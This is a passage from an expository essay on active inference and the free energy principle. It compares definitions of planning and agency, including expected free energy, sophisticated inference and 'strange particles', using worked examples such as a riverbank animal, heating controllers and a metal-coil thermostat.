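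Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, point out that this reasoning requires a definition of free energy in the future, and that expected free energy is only one candidate. They argue that the natural candidate should share two properties with variational free energy. It should measure the divergence between a posterior and a generative model, and it should never be less than the expected surprisal. They construct a quantity that has both, the free energy of the future, and show how it is related to the usual one:

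expected free energy = free energy of the future − information gain

Subtracting the information gain normally takes expected free energy below the expected surprisal. For the animal on the edge of the river, expected free energy is 0.43 nats, while the expected surprisal is the preference cost of 0.93. A system can therefore lower its expected free energy by seeking information without making its future observations any less surprising. "Expected surprise" and "expected free energy" differ by the information gain, although Friston uses the terms interchangeably.

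Millidge and colleagues conclude that information seeking is in the formula for expected free energy "by construction". A system that minimised the free energy of the future would pursue its preferences while exploring as little as possible. They also propose a third quantity, the free energy of the expected future. This is the divergence between the future a system predicts and the one it desires. It includes the same information gain and reduces to variational free energy once an observation is made, so one objective can serve both perception and planning.

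The two routes home show that the choice of objective affects behaviour:

| Objective to minimise | Route with an exact cue | Route in fog, random cue |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy of the future | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Expected free energy | 0 | 0.69 |
| Free energy of the expected future | 0 | 0 |

Only expected free energy favours the clear route. The free energy of the future penalises the clear route for its information as much as it penalises the foggy route for its noise. The free energy of the expected future rewards information, but it also rewards hard-to-predict observations, and here the two rewards cancel out. All three objectives favour the cautious choice of staying back from the edge of the river.

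Millidge and colleagues do not object to using expected free energy. They leave open which objective, if any, the free energy principle requires, and allow that a derivation might exist in continuous time, where the principle was first formulated. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021) likewise notes that expected free energy does not have the general form of a variational free energy.

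Later work has narrowed the gap. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) proves that expected free energy can be recovered from a variational free energy, provided that the generative model is given an extra prior that expresses preferences and "epistemic" priors of a particular form. This answers the complaint about mathematical form, because planning by expected free energy becomes a case of ordinary variational inference. But the information seeking now comes from the epistemic priors, and the theorem does not show that everything that persists must have them.

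Another defence restricts the kind of system considered. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) describes "precise particles", whose states barely fluctuate at random, so that what they do follows predictably from what they sense. People are supposed to be examples. One objection is that neurons are noisy, to which the paper responds that the noise almost disappears when averaged over thousands of neurons. *Reframing the expected free energy* discusses a proposal to derive the various formulas for expected free energy together for systems without random fluctuations.

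Outside that special case, it finds the justification incomplete. For example, in one setting an agent can't have just any preferences about its observations. A sensor that gives the wrong reading 10% of the time will report "dry" at most 90% of the time, even in an animal that never gets wet, so a preference for "dry" readings 99% of the time doesn't fit the model. If the derivation works only for systems without fluctuations, then deriving expected free energy requires a substantial assumption about the system in addition to persistence.

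The distinction between mere and adaptive active inference can still hold, because a system that compares predicted futures differs from one that does not, whichever of the three objectives it uses. But Kirchhoff and colleagues can no longer claim that the principle itself determines how a system must compare those futures.

### A heating controller that plans from the weather forecast

Engineers have long built controllers that use a model to simulate several courses of action, carry out the first part of the best one, and then plan again. This method is called model predictive control, and *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* notes that generalisations of it can simulate active inference.

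Suppose a heating controller is built this way, and at five in the morning the room is at the preferred 20 °C but the temperature outside is forecast to drop sharply. The controller's model predicts that at seven the room will still be at 20 °C if the heater starts now, but at 17 °C if it starts only after the room has begun to cool, because it will not keep up. If the preference and the predictions all have a standard deviation of 1 °C, the risk is zero for starting now and 4.5 nats for waiting. The controller therefore turns on the heater although the room is already warm enough, whereas the thermostat with the metal coil would have left it off.

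The controller would learn the same amount from either plan, so information gain doesn't affect the choice. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) notes that expected free energy without its information term amounts to expected utility, which also underlies optimal control. The controller meets the 2018 definition because it chooses between actions by scoring their predicted consequences. Under Friston and colleagues' definitions, its behaviour would count as "sentient" rather than reactive, but here the word covers planning by predicted outcomes and doesn't imply feeling.

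The controller's own persistence, however, does not depend on reaching its preferred temperature. If the forecast is wrong and the room falls to 12 °C, the people in the house shiver, but the controller's casing, chip and software are unharmed. Its owner can change the preferred temperature to 16 °C, and it will regulate the room to that temperature instead. The riverbank animal's survival does depend on its preference for dry land, because an animal of its kind that came to prefer the water would soon die.

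Kirchhoff and colleagues want adaptive active inference to explain autonomy, which they describe as an organism's capacity to regulate its own internal conditions in a changing world. They link it to what enactivist philosophers call sense-making. The controller, however, regulates somebody else's room. Kirchhoff and colleagues could accept it as a case of adaptive active inference, but the term would then apply to planners whether or not they are alive or autonomous. Or they could add the condition that a system's preferences must describe what it needs in order to persist. This would exclude the controller, but planning would no longer be enough for autonomy, and much of the explanation would come from the added condition.

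The definition as written favours accepting the controller, because it mentions only the selection of actions and the model behind it. The added condition would not give a sharp boundary either. A battery-powered controller might predict its own charge and skip a heating cycle to avoid running flat. It would then have something of its own at stake, but only because an engineer had included the battery in its preferences.

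### The sea squirt

Kirchhoff and colleagues describe the condition of Huygens's pendulums as the "ultimate endgame" to which adaptive systems aspire, and the formula for expected free energy makes some sense of this idea. In a perfectly predictable world, observations bring no information, and a creature already in its preferred states cannot improve on them, so it gains nothing by comparing policies.

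Their example of the sea squirt, however, fits badly with the argument from survival. The attached sea squirt is alive and must still avoid certain states, such as drying out. If it really has switched from adaptive to mere active inference, then an organism can stay alive without choosing between possible futures, at least once it has found the right spot.

Humans have not reached this condition. Kirchhoff and colleagues think this is probably because other people have their own models of the future, which makes them hard to predict.

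## What could make one system more self-evidencing than another

If self-evidencing means raising the evidence for the model a system embodies, the obvious way to compare two systems is by how much evidence each has for its model. Over a long period, this means comparing their average surprisal, since lower surprisal means more evidence.

Suppose a stone lies in a cellar, and someone records its temperature every hour to the nearest degree. The temperature is 12 °C in 98% of the readings and 13 °C in the rest, so the stone's average surprisal is 0.10 nats. Someone else records what a fox is doing every hour and finds it equally often in each of twenty states, such as sleeping in its den or hunting at the edge of a wood. The fox's average surprisal is ln 20, or 3.00 nats, so by this measure the stone is far more self-evidencing than the fox.

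The comparison is unsound because statisticians use model evidence to compare models of the same data, whereas the averages for the stone and the fox come from different observations under different models. If the observer had recorded only whether the fox was alive, the fox's surprisal would have been close to zero. Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, note that surprise also depends on the kind of system. Dry land is very surprising for a fish but not for a fox.

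Scoring two systems under the same preferences removes this problem but creates another: an animal that acts by reflex, without comparing actions, can have lower average surprisal, and so more evidence for its own existence, than an animal that plans. The animal that turns away from the sound of water by reflex gets wet on 1% of its visits to the river, while the animal that plans gets wet on 3.9% of them at a precision of 4. If both prefer to be dry with a probability of 0.99, the reflex animal averages 0.06 nats of surprisal and the planner 0.19.

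A system can also score highly on self-evidencing because of where it lives. Corcoran and colleagues imagine a creature that never acts on its surroundings and only adjusts itself, slowing its metabolism as food runs out. It would starve in almost any environment, but it could survive indefinitely in a perfectly hospitable one.

The period over which we measure a system's evidence also matters. Critics of the free energy principle have asked why an animal that minimises surprise does not stay in a dark, quiet room. The usual reply is that it would get hungry, and hunger is surprising for an animal that normally eats. The evidence for its model would therefore be high over the first hour but very low over a month.

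Corcoran and colleagues conclude that organisms of very different complexity can be equally good models of the same environment. Any useful scale of self-evidencing must therefore depend on what a system's model contains.

### How far a model reaches

On Friston's account, a virus and a vegan both persist and perform inference, but only the vegan's model has "temporal thickness", or temporal depth. A virus may respond adaptively to its surroundings, but it has no model of what its actions would lead to, whereas a vegan can foresee being hungry on a long train journey and pack lunch.

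Friston adds that a model that extends into the future also extends into the past, because the present then falls somewhere within the period it covers. A system with a deep model simulates several futures and selects among them internally, so the vegan can reject a bad lunch without eating it, whereas natural selection works only among competing organisms.

Friston suggests that this difference shows in how long a system takes to return to the same state. He drinks a latte in the park every morning and attends midnight mass every Christmas, whereas a virus is unlikely to have yearly routines. But return time is a poor measure of temporal depth, because Halley's comet returns about every 76 years without having any model of its orbit.

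He also links temporal depth to counterfactual depth, on the grounds that more outcomes are possible further into the future. But looking further ahead adds counterfactual depth only if the model includes alternative actions. A program that predicts the tides for the next fifty years has great temporal depth but no counterfactual depth, because nothing it could do would change the tides.

### From homeostasis to counterfactual inference

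Corcoran and colleagues describe three imaginary creatures, all loosely based on the bacterium *E. coli*, to show how a model might become more elaborate.

The simplest creature swims through a liquid in which food is unevenly spread. It "expects" food molecules at its receptors, and any shortage produces prediction error. If the error has fallen since the last reading, the creature swims straight on. If the error has risen, it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Corcoran and colleagues call these two actions "policies", but the creature chooses between them based on what has just happened and never predicts where a tumble would take it. This is homeostasis, the correction of a vital variable after it has drifted. One noisy reading can send the creature out of a rich patch of food.

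Adding an internal clock and a second layer that tracks slower changes makes the creature capable of allostasis, which means acting in advance to prevent the drift. Its liquid thickens on cold nights, so swimming takes more energy. The creature learns to associate one phase of its clock with this higher energy use and moves its most demanding chemical work to the warmer hours. It then slows down every evening, even an unusually warm one, and treats a single cold morning as noise. This works well in regular conditions, but the creature adjusts slowly to a sudden change, like a traveller with jet lag.

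The most elaborate creature predicts what it would observe if it took different actions under different conditions. Suppose that strong sunlight dries up its food. Tumbling into an unknown area is then riskier on a bright day than on a dull one. A creature that can work this out might stay in the shade when the light is strong and tumble only when its food has nearly run out. It could also move just to find out how bright its surroundings are.

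Corcoran and colleagues use "parametric depth" to mean a hierarchy of faster and slower layers, and "temporal depth" to mean the ability to evaluate the consequences of possible actions. They place the boundary of cognition between a creature that has an internal clock and one that compares possible actions, because only the second can fully detach itself from the present.

Detachment is a rather vague criterion, since the creature with the clock also acts against what it currently senses when it slows down on a warm evening. Corcoran and colleagues accept that this creature is partly detached. A clearer difference is that it follows a single forecast of the night, while the other creature compares at least two forecasts and acts on the result. Acting on such a comparison is close to the 2018 definition of adaptive active inference.

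They don't assign the three creatures to branches of the tree of life. Real *E. coli* is more complex than the simplest creature, and they suspect that every living organism may have some form of allostasis. A bacterium could in principle count as cognitive, but only if its behaviour had no simpler explanation. A heating controller that plans could not, because they reserve the term "cognitive" for biological systems, although their account of counterfactual inference doesn't require life.

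### Planning forwards and working backwards

Friston and colleagues classify systems' behaviour as reactive, sentient or intentional, based on how the systems select actions. Their scheme appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *Neural Computation* in 2025. In the table, G is the expected free energy of an action and H is an extra penalty for actions that lead away from a goal.

| Behaviour | How the system selects an action | Suggested examples |
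|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Responds to its current state without anticipating the outcome | Thermostats |
| Sentient | Probability proportional to exp(−G) | Possibly insects |
| Intentional | Probability proportional to exp(−G − H) | Possibly mammals |

The reactive group also includes Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that looks up the value of each action in a table. Friston and colleagues use simulations to suggest that cultured neurons that learned to play the game Pong were sentient in this sense but not intentional. They offer no comparable evidence for insects or mammals, so the last column of the table is only a conjecture. They also think a baby can't act intentionally because it lacks a precise model of hidden states, so even a mammal would have to acquire the ability.

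An intentional agent calculates H by working backwards from its goal:

1. It starts with the state it intends to reach.
2. It finds every state from which one action leads to that goal, then every state from which one action leads to any of those, and so on.
3. It stops when its current state appears. The number of rounds is the length of the shortest route.
4. It penalises any action that would take it to a state from which it could not reach the goal in the remaining number of steps.

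Suppose an agent is solving a puzzle and has two possible moves. The first makes the puzzle look more like the solution but leads off the shortest route, and has an expected free energy of 0.1. The second stays on the shortest route but makes the puzzle look less like the solution, and has an expected free energy of 0.6. A sentient agent takes the first move with a probability of 0.62. If H adds a penalty of 5 to that move, the probability falls to 0.01.

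Friston and colleagues tested the difference on a version of the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player rearranges four balls on three towers to match a target. There are 360 possible arrangements. They gave two simulated agents the same 100 problems, with up to 12 moves for each. The agent without H solved only those that required four moves or fewer, while the agent with H solved them all. Both agents looked only one step ahead when scoring actions, but the backward calculation could cover up to 64 moves within milliseconds.

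This is a large improvement, although it depends on the agent knowing exactly what its goal is and which moves are possible. It also makes the agent's lookahead ambiguous, because the successful agent predicts observations one step ahead but considers its route up to 64 steps ahead.

The scheme is less clear about where reactive behaviour ends. Friston and colleagues define it by the absence of anticipation, yet their examples of it include KL control, which selects actions to bring anticipated states close to preferred ones when the current state is known. A heating controller that compares forecasts is sentient by their definition, but if it knows the room's temperature exactly, it closely resembles KL control. The definition seems a better guide than the examples, because otherwise a planner would become reactive once it could measure the temperature exactly.

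### Beliefs about one's own future beliefs

In *Sophisticated Inference*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020) call an agent sophisticated if it takes account of how its own beliefs will change. They describe most active inference agents of the time as "unsophisticated or naive" because these agents considered the consequences of action for the world but not for their beliefs.

Their example is a gambling machine with three arms. One of the two side arms tends to win and the other tends to lose, but the player doesn't know which is which. The centre arm leaves the player's winnings unchanged and reveals the better side arm. A player who pulls a side arm can't switch to the other one.

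An example with invented numbers shows why sophistication matters. Suppose the game lasts two pulls, and a player who starts with a side arm must pull it again. The penalty is 0 nats for a win, 2 for no change and 4 for a loss. The better arm wins nine times in ten and the worse arm one time in ten.

| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Pull the same side arm twice | 4.0 nats |
| Pull the centre arm, then a side arm chosen in advance | 4.0 nats |
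| Pull the centre arm, then whichever side arm it reveals | 2.4 nats |

An unsophisticated agent considers only action sequences fixed in advance, so its plans all have the same expected cost. It still prefers the centre arm, because that arm provides 0.69 nats of information, compared with 0.37 for one pull of a side arm. A sophisticated agent prefers the centre arm with more confidence, because it knows it can use what it learns.

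The two agents behave differently if pulling the centre arm carries a penalty of 1 nat. The penalty is greater than the extra information the arm provides, so the unsophisticated agent pulls a side arm. The sophisticated agent still pulls the centre arm, because knowing the answer when it chooses its second arm saves it 1.6 nats.

To plan in this way, an agent scores each action by adding that action's expected free energy to the average score of the actions that would follow, taken over everything the agent might observe in between. This is a search through a tree of possible beliefs, which Friston and colleagues keep manageable by ignoring branches that are too improbable.

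Planning further ahead is no substitute for this. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) reports a 2023 result by Da Costa and colleagues about agents that always take the action with the best score. For these agents, the standard method is optimal when they plan one step ahead but not, in general, when they plan further. The sophisticated method is optimal over any finite number of steps.

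The word "sophistication" comes from economics, where it also covers beliefs about other people's beliefs. A player's sophistication is one if she has beliefs about her opponent, and two if she has beliefs about what her opponent believes about her strategy. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) extends the same tree search to the actions and observations of a second agent. An agent could accurately predict what it will learn from a gambling machine and still have no model of anyone else's mind.

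### A chess program and a foraging jay

The proposals so far combine four properties that can vary separately: how far ahead a system looks, how many alternatives it compares, how many levels its model has, and whether that model includes the system's own future beliefs.

Suppose a simple chess program examines a million positions, up to twelve moves ahead, in a game with one move a minute. Suppose also that a jay looking for fruit can fly to either of two orchards, and that it first flies to a tall tree from which it can see which one has ripe fruit. Assume that the jay plans this rather than following a habit, and that its model has one layer for the season and another for the flight.

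| Property | Chess program | Jay | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in steps | 12 | 2 | Program |
| Horizon in time | 12 minutes | An afternoon | Jay |
| Alternatives compared | About a million positions | A few routes | Program |
| Levels in the model | 1 | 2 | Jay |
| Beliefs about its own future beliefs | None | Expects to know more at the tall tree | Jay |

Even a comparison of planning horizons depends on whether one counts steps or minutes. The program has no beliefs about its own beliefs, and it doesn't need them, because both players can see the whole board. It plans different replies to different moves by its opponent, but it doesn't need to model how its knowledge of the board will improve.

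Other systems in the literature are just as uneven. Corcoran and colleagues' creature with the clock has a two-level hierarchy and anticipates conditions many hours away, but it doesn't compare alternatives. The gambler that pays for the centre arm looks only two pulls ahead and needs no hierarchy, yet it has beliefs about its own future beliefs.

One system is clearly higher than another only if it is at least as high on every property and higher on at least one. A heating controller that plans is higher than a thermostat in this sense, but neither the jay nor the chess program is higher than the other. Ranking them on a single scale would require deciding how many extra positions count as much as an extra hour of foresight, and none of these proposals includes a way to decide that.

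A higher position is not always an advantage, either. Corcoran and colleagues point out that planning takes time and energy, although they expect the benefits to make up for this on average. A jay that spent too long comparing routes would go hungry.

### A bright line or a continuum

Friston and colleagues describe a "bright line" between acting on a model that covers the consequences of action and acting on one that does not. In his 2018 essay, however, Friston describes temporal depth as rising and falling as people wake and sleep. Corcoran and colleagues draw a boundary but acknowledge that they may be wrong, in which case cognition would differ from simpler forms of regulation only in degree, along a single dimension.

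These views are partly compatible. A system either compares the predicted outcomes of at least two actions or it does not, but systems that do can differ in how far they look ahead. A heating controller that plans three hours ahead has a longer horizon than one that plans two hours ahead. A thermostat has no horizon, because its coil does not compare predicted outcomes.

But crossing a sharp mathematical line may not visibly change behaviour. When the precision in the softmax rule is zero, the riverbank animal ignores its predictions and stays back from the edge 50% of the time. Raising the precision to 0.01 takes the animal across the line, but it then stays back 50.1% of the time, so its predictions make almost no difference to whether it drowns.

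The boundary between sentient and intentional behaviour is less sharp. The agent without H failed at five moves because it looked only one step ahead and had to rely on arrangements that resembled the target. With a long enough forward search, it could have found the longer solutions. Friston and colleagues note that an agent with a preference only for a final state needs deep planning to behave intentionally. Working backwards from a distant goal takes much less computation, but that difference is a weak basis for a separate kind of agency.

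The bright line also concerns only the consequences of action. Later work on strange particles draws a different boundary, based on whether a system must infer its own actions.

### Whether depth brings consciousness

Friston separated the virus from the vegan to say which systems are conscious. He proposes that consciousness is inference about one's own future, and that a system with a deep enough model has beliefs about what it is like to act. In support, he observes that unconscious people respond to stimulation only by reflex and only in the present. Researchers studying patients in minimally conscious states sometimes ask them to imagine playing tennis, which requires them to simulate something that is not happening.

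These observations suggest that people lose the ability to plan when they lose consciousness. They don't show that planning produces consciousness, and a heating controller that compares two forecasts is a reason to doubt that it does. Friston also holds that consciousness requires self-consciousness. *Consciousness in active inference* discusses a challenge to such views by the philosopher Raphaël Millière, who argues from empirical evidence that some conscious states lack forms of self-consciousness that ordinary experience includes. Friston says it remains to be seen whether his distinction is useful.

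Hohwy is more cautious about the link. He holds that conscious systems differ from others in how they self-evidence, which allows for differences that no single scale would capture. In the abstract of his talk *Self-evidencing agents*, Hohwy (2026) describes perception, belief updating and decision-making as abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Friston and colleagues use "abductive" more narrowly, for agents that plan without an intended goal. Hohwy's account connects decision-making with perception but doesn't specify to what extent planning makes a system more self-evidencing.

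Another proposed difference is whether a system's model includes the system itself. *The Awareness-First Theory* summarises the Beautiful Loop framework, according to which awareness arises when a system models and updates its own predictive activity as well as the causes of what it senses. This resembles sophisticated inference, but a system could do one without the other. The gambler at the machine can predict what it will believe after pulling the centre arm without monitoring how its predictions work in general.

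*The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on a narrower claim, that conscious content changes only when there is active inference. Their theory also implies that less active inference, or less confidence in it, should slow these changes. Active inference here includes mental actions such as shifting attention, so researchers can reduce it but probably can't remove it from a conscious person.

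The experiment uses motion-induced blindness, in which a stationary target at the edge of vision seems to vanish against a moving pattern. Once the target vanishes, participants in the active condition move their eyes to where it was. In the passive condition, they keep their eyes still while the display moves to reproduce the same sequence of images on the retina. The theory predicts that the target will reappear sooner in the active condition. If it reappears at the same time or later, the researchers will count this as strong evidence against the theory.

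Friston is taking part alongside proponents of two rival theories, and data collection was under way when the protocol appeared in December 2025. The experiment varies how actively people sample a display, but not how far ahead they can plan. A positive result would support a link between action and awareness in human vision, but it would leave open whether planning further ahead makes any system more conscious.

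## Strange particles, which must infer their own actions

The 2018 definition identifies agents by whether they compare possible actions. A second formal proposal is based instead on which parts of a system affect which others. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) sort "particles" into kinds. A particle is anything with a Markov blanket, such as a molecule, a planet or a person. They suggest that one kind, the strange particle, may be the right description of sentient behaviour. A strange particle's active states have no direct effect on its internal states, so it has to infer its own actions from what it senses. The paper was published in 2023 in *Physics of Life Reviews*, which also published a series of commentaries on it.

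### Probabilities for whole paths

Friston's argument from persistence assigns each state a probability based on how much time a system spends in it. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* interprets these long-run probabilities as the system's preferences. This works only if the probabilities stabilize, which they do not for a caterpillar that turns into a butterfly.

The 2022 paper gives probabilities to paths, meaning whole sequences of states over some period. Caterpillar, pupa, butterfly is a likely path. The reverse order has practically no chance of happening, although it contains the same three states. The mathematics starts from an equation of motion:

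rate of change = flow + random fluctuation

The flow is the system's typical motion from each state. A path that follows the flow closely is more probable than one that departs from it. Physicists call the measure of this departure the path's "action", which is unrelated to acting on the world. Suppose a lizard in the sun warms by 1 °C an hour on average, with random departures that have a standard deviation of 1 °C. If it starts at 20 °C, its most probable path is 20, 21, 22. The path 20, 20, 22 falls short by 1 °C in the first hour and overshoots by 1 °C in the second, so its action is ½(1² + 1²), or 1 nat. That makes it e⁻¹, or about 0.37, times as probable as the first path. The calculation works even if the lizard never settles at a temperature.

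Pagnoni (2023), in *An exciting path ahead*, welcomes this as an answer to enactivist critics of the steady-state assumption. It does answer them, but it still assumes that the flow itself stays the same over "some relevant time interval". One flow could cover both the caterpillar and the butterfly only if the description included whatever differs between them.

Sheikhbahaee, Safron and colleagues (2024) complain in *From Physics to Sentience* that nobody specifies which intervals are relevant. This matters in practice because the 2022 paper represents a path by its position, velocity, acceleration and higher derivatives at a single moment, and reconstructs the nearby stretch from them. For a pendulum at the bottom of its swing, the position and first three derivatives predict almost exactly where it will be a twelfth of a cycle later. After half a cycle the pendulum is back at the bottom,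 but the position predicted from the same four numbers is twice as far out as it ever swings. More derivatives would extend the range, but how many a modeller needs depends on the interval.

### Three divisions

The first division is between inert particles, which have no active states, and active particles, which have them. How a particle is classified depends partly on how the modeller labels its states. Van Es and Kirchhoff's pebble counts as active because they treated its release of heat as an active state. A modeller who grouped the heat at its surface with the sensory states could call the same pebble inert.

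The second division is based on whether random fluctuations noticeably affect a particle's motion. A pollen grain in water is dissipative because it jitters as molecules strike it. A planet is conservative because the fluctuations are negligible at its scale, so it follows a smooth, predictable path.

The third division is between ordinary and strange particles. In an ordinary particle, active states can directly influence internal states. In a strange particle they cannot:

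ordinary: rate of change of internal states = f(sensory, active, internal) + fluctuation

strange: rate of change of internal states = f(sensory, internal)

The second equation has no fluctuation term because a strange particle must also be conservative. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (Sandved-Smith and Da Costa, 2024) justifies this by assuming that the particle is large and that the modeller describes it coarsely. Internal states still drive active states, and active states may still affect sensory states directly.

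The active states of a strange particle do not directly influence its internal states. Albarracin (2024), in *Comment on "Path integrals, Particular Kinds, and Strange Things"*, reverses this, writing that the internal states do not directly influence the active states. If that were so, the internal states could not affect the outside world, because they can do so only through active states.

### From a missing connection to a plan

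The argument that a strange particle infers its actions, and in some sense plans them, runs as follows:

1. In an ordinary particle, sensory and active states together separate the inside from the outside. Internal states encode beliefs about external states, given both.
2. In a strange particle, internal states respond only to sensory states and to one another. Sensory paths alone then screen them off from everything else.
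3. Active states are now in the same position as external states. Both are hidden causes of what the particle senses.
4. Each internal path can therefore stand for a joint belief about external and active paths. This requires different sensory paths to produce different internal paths, since otherwise one internal path would have to stand for two beliefs.
5. The particle can be described as minimising the free energy of this joint belief, which the literature calls generalised free energy.
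6. A joint belief needs a prior probability for each active path. For particles without appreciable fluctuations, the probability of an active path falls as its expected free energy (the score that active inference gives to policies) rises.

Generalised free energy is ordinary variational free energy with actions added to the variables the particle infers. It equals the average of ln q(external, active) − ln p(external, active, sensory) under the particle's current beliefs, q.

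Suppose a fish feels water rushing past its sides. It may be swimming, a current may be flowing, or both. Swimming has a prior probability of 0.7 and a current 0.4, independently of each other. The rushing sensation has a probability of 0.9 if either or both are happening and 0.1 if neither is. While the fish's beliefs remain at the prior, its generalised free energy is 0.50 nats. When they reach the posterior, the probability of swimming has risen to 0.83 and of a current to 0.48, and free energy has fallen to the surprisal of the sensation, 0.28 nats.

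Planning enters through the prior of 0.7 for swimming. If this prior comes from expected free energy, as in step 6, swimming scores 0.85 nats better than keeping still. A fish that "expects" to swim because swimming would lead to food, and whose internal states then drive its fins, acts as a planner would. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues present this as a move from control to planning and from homeostasis to allostasis. For example, a person who drinks before a long walk acts on a path in which thirst never becomes severe.

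*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) restates step 6 as a description of natural systems at the scale of classical mechanics, whose internal and active paths follow a distribution set by expected free energy. An observer can use this description to work out which paths to expect, but it doesn't establish that anything inside the system has calculated a score. Sheikhbahaee and colleagues point out that the 2022 paper uses "as if" language throughout for particles with goals.

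Inferring future sensations doesn't have to involve expected free energy either. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) treats active inference as the problem of inferring a probability distribution over what an agent will sense, and solves it with standard approximation methods.

Removing the fluctuations also has an odd effect on step 4. If nothing random happens inside a strange particle or at its boundary, its starting state and sensory path together determine its internal path and, in turn, its active path. Anyone who knew the starting state and the complete sensory record could therefore work out exactly what the particle had done. The fish above is uncertain whether it is swimming only because the example gives it a single sensation. With a complete record, only future actions remain uncertain, so the claim about planning depends heavily on how far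 ahead the paths extend. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues deliberately leave this time horizon vague.

### The wiring of a thermostat

The thermostat with the metal coil is a good test of the definition. Let the room's air be the external state, the temperature at the coil's surface the sensory state, the bend of the coil the internal state, and the heater the active state. The heater warms the air, the air warms the surface, and the surface temperature changes the bend. The heater doesn't directly affect the bend, so the thermostat meets the wiring condition for a strange particle.

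It seems to meet the others too. The coil is far too large for molecular fluctuations to matter. Different temperature histories bend it in different ways, so each history of bending can stand for a different belief. An observer can also complete the pairing with beliefs about actions. For example, if the coil has been at 17 °C for ten minutes, the heater has been on for ten minutes.

A modeller could exclude the thermostat by treating the switch, rather than the coil, as its internal state. The switch is closed at both 17 °C and 18 °C, so different sensory paths would lead to the same internal path, and the condition in step 4 would fail. But this exclusion would not depend on whether the thermostat plans, and treating the coil as the internal state would reverse it.

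Small design changes make the mismatch clearer. Many old thermostats contain a heat anticipator, a resistor that warms the coil whenever the heater is running, so that the switch opens before the room gets too hot. If the resistor acts on the coil directly, the active state influences the internal state and the thermostat becomes an ordinary particle. Adding a crude allowance for the future therefore makes the thermostat lose the strange status that is supposed to go with anticipation. A heating controller that plans from the weather forecast can also be strange or ordinary, depending on how it is wired.

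| Device | Does the heater directly affect internal states? | Wiring | Compares predicted outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal-coil thermostat | No | Strange | No |
| The same thermostat with a heat anticipator | Yes, it warms the coil | Ordinary | No |
| Planning controller that senses only the room | No | Strange | Yes |
| Planning controller with the heater's status written into its memory | Yes | Ordinary | Yes |

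All four combinations occur, so the wiring neither guarantees adaptive active inference nor is necessary for it. A defender could treat the heater's status signal as a sensory state, since active states may influence sensory states in a strange particle. The last controller would then count as strange without any change to its hardware. The same reclassification would make the thermostat with the anticipator strange too.

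Lengthening the time horizon doesn't exclude the thermostat either. If the coil reads 17 °C at dusk in January, the heater will probably run for much of the night, and an observer who knows the house and the climate could assign a probability to each possible pattern of heating. The coil's bend would then "encode" a belief about the heater's actions for the next twelve hours. The planning controller differs from the thermostat because it compares predicted outcomes. The 2018 definition requires that comparison, but the definition of a strange particle does not.

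Friston, Da Costa and colleagues could accept the thermostat as strange, because they claim only that strange particles look as if they infer their actions. The typology would then identify systems that an observer can describe as planning, a much larger group than those that actually plan. Sheikhbahaee and colleagues make a similar objection to the 2022 paper's interchangeable use of "autonomy" and "agency". They distinguish systems driven by meaningful internal dynamics from those that can plan to achieve explicitly represented goals.

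Engineers can design a system to have beliefs about its own actions. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026), for example, the agent plans by inferring its own control states.

### A fish that doesn't know it is swimming

Pagnoni takes strange particles to be sentient beings. He reasons that their generative models must include beliefs about the consequences of their own actions, and therefore a sense of a self that extends through time. An example in the 2022 paper suggests otherwise. To an observer, a fish seems to search for food, but from the fish's point of view, the water happens to carry it towards food, and "it just believes this is how the world works".

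According to Sandved-Smith and Da Costa, a strange particle has beliefs about external and active paths but not about its own internal paths. It can infer that a movement is taking place, but it has no belief about how that movement depends on its internal states. Inferring an action is therefore different from recognising oneself as its author, and the sense of self that Pagnoni describes would need more than this inference.

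They propose adding metacognition, which they define as having beliefs about one's own beliefs. An earlier commentary, *Towards a Bayesian mechanics of metacognitive particles* (Da Costa and Sandved-Smith, 2024), divided the internal states of a strange particle into two levels. The higher level can influence the lower one directly, but it receives information about the lower level only through sensory states, so it has to infer what the lower level is doing. The commentary's example is a person who is surprised to find that coffee no longer tastes of anything, looks inward for the reason, and acts on it.

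The later paper calls this arrangement passive, and adds an active one in which a particle contains another particle with its own Markov blanket. The inner particle senses the parameters of the outer one's beliefs and can change them, for example by raising the precision of a belief, which Sandved-Smith and Da Costa treat as a stand-in for attention. Because the inner particle has beliefs about the outer one's internal states, it can also form a belief that those states cause the outer particle's actions. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa propose that this belief is the sense of agency.

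The commentary called every particle without metacognition "cognitive", on the grounds that such a particle holds beliefs about the world. The later paper uses the word more carefully, only for particles whose internal paths can be matched to beliefs about external paths, so having a blanket no longer makes a particle cognitive.

The thermostat, however, passes this stricter test because its coil follows the temperature. An engineer could add a second device that measures how much the coil's bend fluctuates and makes the switch less sensitive when the readings are erratic. By the definitions above, that device could count as having beliefs about the coil's "beliefs" and acting on them. The modified thermostat would still be no more aware of heating the room than the fish is of swimming. This doesn't refute Sandved-Smith and Da Costa, because they argue only that such an architecture is necessary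 for a sense of agency.

Sheikhbahaee and colleagues think it is premature to connect strange particles with sentience at all. They accept a thin sense of the word, in which a self-evidencing system responds to information according to what that information means for the system's own persistence, but they warn against confusing this with consciousness. They write that a conscious brain clearly refers to itself, but that some things refer to themselves without being conscious.

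## Having a model of the future, or only being described by one

The thermostat with the metal coil counted as a strange particle because an observer could pair each bend of the coil with a belief about the heater. The 2018 definition of adaptive active inference seems stricter because it requires a system to have a generative model of the future. But "having" such a model might only mean that an observer can write down one that fits the system's behaviour, in which case the line between mere and adaptive active inference would depend on the observer.

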